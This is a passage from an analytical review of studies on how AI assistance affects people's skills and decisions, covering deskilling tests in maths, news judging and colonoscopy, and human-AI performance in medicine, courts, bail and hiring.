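Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran withdrawal tests on 1,222 people in three experiments. Two used fraction problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. Some people could ask a chatbot beside the problem for anything from a hint to the full answer, then lost access to it for the last three problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

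The reading experiment took about 13 minutes. Everyone answered one question alone, then five with or without GPT-5, then three alone. The comparison group had a sidebar of general reading tips, which also disappeared before the last three questions. The table shows how the 168 people who passed the initial checks did on those questions. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two rows.

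| Last three reading questions | Had AI earlier (85 people) | Never had AI (83 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 76% | 89% |
| Skipped | 8% | 1% |
| Wrong answer | 16% | 10% |

The differences in solving and skipping were each about 0.42 standard deviations, with 95% intervals from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. The effect is probably real, but its size could range from slight to large.

Skipping accounts for about seven of the 13 points by which the AI group fell behind. Liu and colleagues also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, because nobody could have read the text in that time. Many people in the AI group probably stopped trying, while the other group benefited from having just answered five questions by themselves. Five assisted questions are unlikely to have damaged anyone's ability to read.

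The fraction experiments give less clear evidence on whether people give up more after losing the AI. In the first, people who had used AI solved fewer problems and skipped more once it was removed. In the larger second experiment, they solved fewer problems but didn't skip significantly more. To check whether the AI group had simply ended up with weaker people, Liu and colleagues looked only at those who had solved all three opening problems. Those who had used AI solved 78% of the final problems, compared with 85% for the others.

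One of the three fraction problems in the final test had also appeared earlier, while the AI was available. People who had solved it without the AI the first time had an advantage, so the test partly measured memory of that problem.

How people used the AI seems to have mattered too. In the second fraction experiment, people who said they had asked for answers did worse on the final problems than every other group, and worse than on their own opening problems. Liu and colleagues think the results for people who asked for hints tentatively support trying an AI that guides people with questions. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have already cared less about the task. The fall from their opening scores is also hard to interpret, because each opening problem needed one operation and two of the final ones needed several.

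Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. An AI that finishes a task in seconds may make unaided work feel slow and tiresome, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either explanation. They also didn't include a delayed test, so the effect might have vanished within the hour. In a chess-training experiment described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, differences between groups did persist in tests weeks after the training ended.

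### A month of judging the news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new ones without the chatbot. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with web search and had instructions to persuade people who were wrong and reinforce the views of people who were right.

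| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the AI, compared with just before using it | +21.3 points on average |
| New items just after using the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items at the start of the session, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (95% interval −15.3 to +1.7) |

The 15-point fall is the difference between two tests that both came straight after a conversation with the AI, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a comparison with how people did before the study. Scores at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because by then people had gone two weeks without the chatbot. Those scores fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that people lost skill, but it is fairly good evidence that a month of expert help taught them very little,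 since even the top of the interval is a gain of less than two points.

The study had no group that judged news for a month without AI. Participants may have been bored by their third 40-minute session of the same task, which could explain some of the larger fall.

Nearly all of the fall in accuracy on the tests after AI use came from fake items, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items barely changed. If people had only become more willing to call items real, their accuracy on real items would have risen, so they also seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones. Rani and colleagues suggest that people who trusted the AI to check stories stopped scrutinising them. People had little reason to keep scrutinising them, because the researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged before the study began. When people started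 out wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations.

Many participants thought they were learning. Rani and colleagues put 18 of the 67 in a group that began sceptical and came to believe that the AI was teaching them, although average performance did not improve. (They sorted participants into five types from their written comments. The types are loose, as the same person appears as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.)

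The researchers also looked at whether some kinds of conversation helped people more than others. They used a language model to label the strategies in each conversation, then correlated each strategy with accuracy on fake items. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy always rose in step with the strategy, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| What the chatbot did | Accuracy with the AI | Accuracy just afterwards, without it |
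|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions | −0.18 | +0.29 |
| Probed deeper over several messages | −0.12 | +0.19 |
| Pointed to flaws in the image | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Played devil's advocate | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Asked how confident the person was | −0.11 | −0.42 |

People who were asked guiding questions made slightly worse judgements during the conversation and better ones afterwards. In MIT News, the team describes this as the difference between an AI that acts as a coach and one that acts as a crutch. Danry adds that an AI that gives direct answers is more likely to make people rely on it, while one that asks questions is better at getting them to learn.

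These correlations are poor evidence for that claim, though it may well be true. Nobody assigned the strategies at random, and the chatbot's replies depended on whether the person was already right. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with people's accuracy before they spoke to the AI in each session. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, but the chatbot may simply have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. The correlations also rest on about 48 observations. With 21 possible strategies and several outcomes, a result as borderline as the correlation between guiding questions and accuracy afterwards (p = 0.047) could easily occur by chance.

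### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Experienced doctors have much more skill to lose than people judging headlines for the first time. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

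Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the detector was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

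Both figures are for doctors working without AI. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse* (Rogelberg, 2025) wrongly gives the first figure as the rate with AI.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. If AI exposure caused the fall, it probably didn't erase in three months what they had learned over decades. It may instead have made them less attentive on days without the detector. Romańczyk told Rogelberg that they may have got used to looking for the green box the AI draws around a suspected polyp, but the team collected no data on why detection fell.

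A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have examined them faster. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause.

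The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls. In the best one, the rate fell 12 points from 39.7%. Some of that may be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good few months are followed by more ordinary ones.

After adjusting for patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The second group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and that alone should have raised the detection rate. But the reason for the colonoscopy wasn't recorded in 37% of cases, so the adjustment may have missed important differences between patients.

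The results with AI are a further reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the detector found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials had found that such detectors raise the rate by about eight points. So either the doctors had declined so much that the AI only partly made up for it, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because it had already made the doctors in the comparison groups worse. If the second explanation is right, much of the six-point fall was not caused by a loss of skill.

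A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI during those months would help to separate the two. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in random order.

### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closer to a proper withdrawal test in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

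| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

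The result for experienced doctors is reassuring, but it contradicts the Polish result less than it appears to. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of roughly five points to a rise of roughly two. The AI had also made no clear difference to these doctors while they used it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone, which would fit reduced attention better than lost skill.

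The Norwegian study has no comparison group either. The less experienced doctors did their last colonoscopies, on average, about 17 months after their first, and would probably have improved in that time anyway. If so, a result showing no change could hide some harm.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a study that followed 53 doctors in Japan for three years. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors with high detection rates continued to improve, while those with low rates did not change significantly. This is evidence against a steep decline in unaided skill, but nobody knows whether the doctors would have improved faster if they had never used AI.

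*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, questions whether the detection rate is the right measure. Doctors in that study found more adenomas with AI but found large adenomas and cancers more often without it. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063), although these were too rare for a precise comparison. A withdrawal test that counts every adenoma equally could therefore miss a change in doctors' ability to find the growths that matter most to patients.

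*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a later review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair. The Polish study is a good reason to run a randomised withdrawal test with doctors, but it doesn't yet justify assuming that AI erodes their skills.

### Learning from a system and keeping the gain

For students and trainees, the greater danger is that they never acquire the skill. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics, which found that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning. They also cite a randomised trial of knowledge retention in which Barcaui describes ChatGPT as a "cognitive crutch", and work by Shen and Tamkin on skill formation among programmers. Students have learned less if they fall behind others who had to do the work themselves, even if their own skills don't decline.

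An AI system can also teach its users. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with an AI detector did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without one. A box around a polyp that a beginner would have missed may show her what to look for next time. But with only six doctors, one or two talented trainees could account for the whole difference.

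Professional Go is better suited to this kind of learning. Players study with programs that are far stronger than any human, then compete without them, so every tournament game is a sort of withdrawal test. A player can return to a position repeatedly and see how much each move would have hurt her chances of winning. She also has good reason to understand the program's answer rather than just copy it, because she will have to play without it. A loan officer, by contrast, usually sees the score once, never learns whether it was right, and will have another score to consult tomorrow.

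### Does unaided skill matter if the tool is always there?

If an AI system is always available, a bank could reasonably say that it cares about how well officers decide with the system, and that practising without it wastes time and leads to worse decisions for applicants.

Occasional outages are not a strong reply by themselves. Suppose that, compared with doctors who have never used AI, doctors who use a detector have a detection rate eight percentage points higher when it is on and six points lower when it is off. Patients are then better off on average as long as the detector is on for more than about 43% of colonoscopies (6 ÷ 14). If trials have overstated the benefit in the way Budzyń and colleagues suspect, and the true gain is only two points, the threshold rises to 75%. A hospital whose system fails one day in a hundred is well above both thresholds, and it could also postpone routine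 examinations until the system is working again.

The average is misleading when the system fails at the worst moment and people must act immediately. Rogelberg gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals disrupted the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly manually in conditions they had not properly trained for. They followed inaccurate information from the flight director, an automated display that shows pilots how to steer. Bainbridge argued that people have to take over when the job is hardest.

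Unfamiliar cases, such as a new kind of loan applicant, raise a similar problem even when the assistant is working. An officer can help only if she knows enough to recognise that something is different. Being good at ordinary applications doesn't guarantee this, so a withdrawal test should include some unusual ones.

The best answer to the objection is that people need to catch the system's errors even if it never goes down. The invented loan officer, working alone, would be right on 75 of the 150 applications that the system gets wrong. With the system, she keeps 40% of those right answers and so catches 30 errors. Suppose that after several years of using it, she would be right on only 45 of the 150 alone. If she still keeps 40% of her right answers, she will catch 18 errors. Her error-catching rate falls from 20% to 12%, but her overall accuracy with the system falls only from 84.6% to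 83.4%, which the bank might never notice.

Lynn Wu, a professor at Wharton, also points out in Rogelberg's article that AI systems learn from human data, so if people become bad at a task, future systems may too. This is less of a worry when the right answer comes from an independent source, such as a laboratory test on a polyp, than when the only available answer is an expert's opinion.

The objection does hold for skills that play no part in this. A bank can let its officers forget how to calculate monthly repayments by hand, because a second calculator can check the first. It should be more careful to preserve their ability to tell whether a payslip is plausible if only an officer's doubts would expose a wrong score.

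## Results from clinics, courts and hiring

Many of the experiments described so far tested students or online participants, who had little at stake and no special knowledge. Professionals might handle AI advice better because they have training, answer for their mistakes, and often have information the system lacks, such as how ill a patient looks. But they might also handle it worse, because they have less time and the system may be wrong so rarely that they stop checking.

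Most studies of professionals reproduce only some of the conditions of real work. A physician who reads a written case in a trial can draw on her experience, but she has no patient to examine, no other patients waiting, and no risk of harming anyone.

### Physicians and written cases

In 2024, a randomised trial gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those who could use a language model scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. Access to the model barely improved physicians' scores, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

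A 2025 trial of decisions about patient care had more favourable results. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

One explanation for the 2024 result was that physicians didn't know how to question the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) therefore gave GPT-4 a fixed procedure in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The model analysed the case, compared its analysis with the physician's, listed the disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources, and then consulted the model.

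| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physician who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than physicians did without it, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. The cases were the same as in 2024 and the unaided scores were almost identical, so Everett and colleagues credit the procedure for the improvement. That is plausible, but no trial randomly assigned physicians to either the procedure or an ordinary chatbot, and the physicians in the later trial may have been more used to AI.

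The trial also showed a weakness in using AI for a second opinion. The model was supposed to analyse each case independently, but it could see the physician's answer if she had gone first. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when she went first and 3% of the time when the model did. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation when the model was partly repeating her answer.

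Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used conversations instead of written cases. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of these, an assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The physicians' first choice was right in 57.0% and 47.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians without the assistant couldn't look anything up, so an ordinary reference book might have provided some of the same benefit. (One of the authors works for the company that makes the assistant.)

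The assistant also ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, hidden from the physician. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave a matching wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see the assistant and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Physicians and the assistant therefore made most of these matching errors independently, on hard cases. The 17-point difference may reflect overreliance, but it was not statistically significant.

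### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

A physician and an AI that look at the same X-ray often notice the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people with separate evidence. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists don't account for this. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, describes the work in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025).

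More than 225 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. On average, using the AI didn't change their accuracy. They moved towards its assessment, which made them more accurate when it was confident, especially when it was confident that a patient was healthy. When it was uncertain, they were less accurate than without it.

Moehring attributes this to two mistakes. Radiologists give the AI's assessment less weight than its accuracy deserves, which Moehring calls "AI neglect", and they treat it as independent of their own.

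An invented case illustrates the second mistake. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in others, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. The AI also reports 31%, based on the same shadow, so its report adds no new evidence and she should stay at 31%. If she treats the report as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again, reaches 16 to 9, or 64%, and may treat a patient who probably doesn't have pneumonia.

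Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but could make the second worse. Not all professionals make the same mistakes. In a related experiment, fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when it put the chance that a statement was true at 95%. Moehring found that the main cause was overconfidence in their own information.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

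*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

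Physicians who received only unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases. Those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3%, and their first-choice diagnoses were right in 76.1% of cases. If the planted errors didn't lower the second group's accuracy on the three cases with unaltered advice, its first-choice accuracy on the cases with faulty advice was only about 62%. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the second group would have done better with no advice. But it does show that physicians were still vulnerable to faulty advice after 20 hours of training.

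Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
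|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all three experience levels were about equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so an evaluation that used only correct suggestions would not have shown the benefit of experience. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

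These errors were far more common than those of most deployed systems. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI assistance in which the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, so professionals do not always miss rare errors. The comparison with mammograms is loose, however, because the tasks differ and some of the 120 errors may have been easy to spot.

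In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use cited sources to decide whether to trust an AI. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Readers can calculate separate scores for right and wrong advice from the reported counts.

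| Decisions | Physician alone | After seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 644 where the AI was right (q1) | 73% | 90% |
| 92 where the AI was wrong (q0) | 52% | 34% |
| All 736 | 70.8% | 82.6% |

Like the invented loan officer, the real physicians improved greatly overall but caught errors at a lower rate. The AI alone would have been right 87.5% of the time. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without the AI, but a second look alone is unlikely to explain a 12-point gain.

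Physicians who had started with the right answer when the AI was wrong were much more likely to keep it if they thought no citation supported the AI. They kept it in 23 of 25 such cases, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one citation did.

It was reasonable to give the citations some weight, because the AI was right on 93% of questions where most of the physicians thought the citations supported its answer and 66% where they didn't. But nobody randomly varied the citations, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Asking physicians to inspect the sources was not enough to prevent overreliance. An irrelevant citation is easier to reject than one that seems relevant but doesn't settle the question.

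### Two trials in working clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, built a GPT-4o assistant into its medical records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study at the same network, describes the assistant as a safety net that runs automatically at points such as diagnosis and treatment. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested it in 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly chose which of 103 clinical officers would have the assistant. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. Those in the study saw 9,691 enrolled patients.

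Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations rated the assisted officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). A modest benefit is quite possible, but a large one is unlikely. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the officer decides, which leaves little room for better decisions to reduce failures.

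The officers also often set aside advice that reviewers thought was good. An expert panel examined 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored the rest. The panel thought the officers' response was justified only 28% of the time. On this evidence, underreliance was a bigger problem than overreliance.

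However, the panel read records while the officers saw patients, and a study in Nigeria suggests that this difference matters a great deal. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers at two clinics examined 660 patients. They wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient. In the 491 visits for which the researchers had correctly randomised the order of the plans, the physician also rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

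The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians saw little or no improvement. They found some error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's advice lowered that share by only about one percentage point, which could be chance.

Academic doctors, who read the notes of 59 selected patients without meeting them, judged that assistance cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met those patients put the reduction at four points, again within the range of chance. The academic doctors had more training and may have been better at foreseeing long-term risks. But the model may also have made the plans look better on paper without making them more suitable for the patients. If so, the improved notes in Kenya are weaker evidence of better care than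 they appear.

Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. After receiving the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary tests for malaria but more for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more patients with any of the three conditions.

The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and they were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Giving them the final decision therefore did little to filter out poor advice. Part of the problem was that the model had only what the health worker had written down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved but still closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physician's.

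### Members of the public

A patient who consults a chatbot at home has no medical training to help them judge its advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read a description of someone's symptoms, then tried to identify a relevant condition and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever source they preferred.

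The models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full description, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of the conversations, so about 25 points were lost before the user had an answer to consider. Users often left out important symptoms, and the models sometimes misunderstood what they wrote. About another 35 points were lost because users didn't pick the right condition from the model's answers. Giving the model more medical knowledge would do little to reduce either loss. Asking users for missing symptoms might reduce the first, and a clearer final recommendation might reduce the second.

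The models themselves were not very good at choosing what to do. They were right 56.3% of the time with the full description, and their users were right less than 44.2% of the time. These models are now old, but *CARE-Bench* also cites a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

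### Reviewing default judgments

One of the clearest successes is in the courts. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, meaning the company wins without a contest. Staff are supposed to check first that the company has proved its claim. In Los Angeles, they have about four minutes per case, and the average case file is 55 pages long. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

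Researchers built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued within four years of the last payment. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the relevant passage, with a link to the page. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant.

Students with the assistant judged 93.7% of requirements correctly on average, compared with 88.4% for those without it, and were 26% faster. The assistant alone judged about 92.7% correctly. The assisted students did better than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, although these differences were not statistically significant.

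Worledge and colleagues also compared how students with and without the assistant handled the same cases. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students judged correctly. Overall, they gained more from accepting correct recommendations than they lost from accepting wrong ones.

Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, as students without the assistant often rejected valid claims. The results for serious defects are promising but based on few cases. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 claims for the wrong amount and 9 of the 11 cases that the court should have rejected outright. Students without it caught 11 and 8, respectively.

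The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, neither of which court staff normally have. The court had rejected none of 92 sampled requests for the defects in the audit, though six should have failed. Court staff might gain more than the students did, because they start from a lower level. Or they might accept the recommendations without opening the files, since four minutes per case leaves little time to do anything else.

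### Risk scores and judges

Risk scores have changed judges' decisions much less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on bail, sentencing and parole and concluded that the scores have had "at most modest effects". An earlier review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of them had a serious risk of bias. The randomised Dane County trial found no significant change in errors.

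Judges often override the scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little evidence of overreliance. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were increasingly deferring to it.

Whether overriding the algorithm helps depends on what the judge knows and how well she uses it. A score usually includes age and criminal record but not what a lawyer says in court. Angelova and colleagues, whose work the review describes, studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were more likely to detain people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to detain people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. So information missing from the score can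 justify an override, but it can also distract the judge and lead to a worse decision.

Judges also seem to give too much weight to the current charge. The review cites a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. High-risk defendants were most likely to be released if their current charge was minor. A risk score could correct this, but only if judges let it change their decisions in such cases.

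### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In hiring, researchers disagree about whether people should pay more attention to the AI's recommendations or have no part in the decision. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) examines the experiment behind this dispute. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The applicants' real scores on an international test were known. Some recruiters had no AI, some had one that was right 75% of the time, and others had one that was right 85% of the time.

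Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel" and attributes it to incentives, because recruiters gain less from checking carefully when the AI is usually right. In *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick cites the experiment as a warning that good AI can make people careless and worse at their jobs.

Collins draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the recruiters' accuracy, which he worked out from the paper's regression results.

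| AI available | Recruiter's accuracy | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Worse AI | 75.4% | 75% |
| Better AI | 74.4% | 85% |

Recruiters who had stopped paying attention and accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have scored 85%. The recruiters actually scored 74.4%, so they must have overridden at least one recommendation in ten, and most of their overrides must have been wrong. Collins therefore argues that employers should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one.

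The recruiters seem to have put in less effort while keeping control, which is a bad combination because an override is only useful if some thought has gone into it. More attention might have improved their overrides. But recruiters with the worse AI paid more attention and only broke even, so there is no sign that attention would have recovered the missing ten points.

The case for leaving recruiters out is strong for this task, where they had only the application and the only goal was to predict a test score. It's weaker for a real vacancy, where a recruiter might also know what the team needs or have spoken to the applicant.

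Collins also doubts that the difference between the two AI groups would replicate. On the preregistered measure, which combined accuracy with confidence, recruiters with the worse AI did better by a barely statistically significant margin. The two groups also read different descriptions of the AI, such as "performing very well" and "performing well", so the wording may have affected them as much as the quality of the advice. He thinks the effect on time and effort is more likely to replicate.

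### What separates the successes from the failures

The table lists the studies that measured all three arms or allow an estimate of them. Their scores measure different things, so only the differences within each row are meaningful.

| Task | Person alone | System alone | Assisted person | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2024 trial | 74% | 90% | 76% | +2 | −14 |
| Diagnosis, AI's analysis first | 75% | 87% | 85% | +10 | −2 |
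| Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | +11.8 | −4.9 |
| Default judgments | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% | +5.3 | +1.0 |
| Recruitment, worse AI | 72.3% | 75% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| Recruitment, better AI | 72.3% | 85% | 74.4% | +2.1 | −10.6 |

People did not reliably make more accurate decisions when the AI assisting them was more accurate. The recruiters did no better with an AI that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, and the physicians in 2024 scored only two points higher with a model that scored 90% by itself.

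The default-judgment assistant had the advantage that its users could check an answer much faster than they could find it. For example, a quotation from the file is nearly enough to confirm when someone last made a payment. The dermatologists also had citations, but deciding whether a general passage applied to a particular patient took the same expertise as answering the question. The recruiters had nothing to check the AI's prediction against.

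It also matters whether the relevant facts are available. In the default-judgment study, the file contained all of them. In Nigeria, some of what the physician learned from a patient never reached the health worker or the model, so discussion between them could not supply it. Judges, by contrast, have information that the score leaves out, but they don't always know which parts of it are useful.

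Finally, decisions are easier to improve than their consequences. The legal requirements had definite answers, so a more accurate review was already a success. In Kenya, a better treatment plan could improve outcomes only by changing what happened to patients who would probably have recovered anyway. The Los Angeles court and Worledge's team are planning a year-long study of the assistant's effects in practice, which should show whether staff with four minutes per case still open the page the assistant cites.

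## Designing assistance that keeps people thinking

The students who used the Los Angeles assistant could check most of its answers by clicking a link. Checking takes longer in most tasks, but a team can still influence how much people think for themselves. It can choose whether the assistant helps with a particular case, when the help appears, what form it takes, and who makes the final decision if the person and the system disagree. These choices usually slow the work down, and some of the most useful ones annoy users.

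### Whether to help at all

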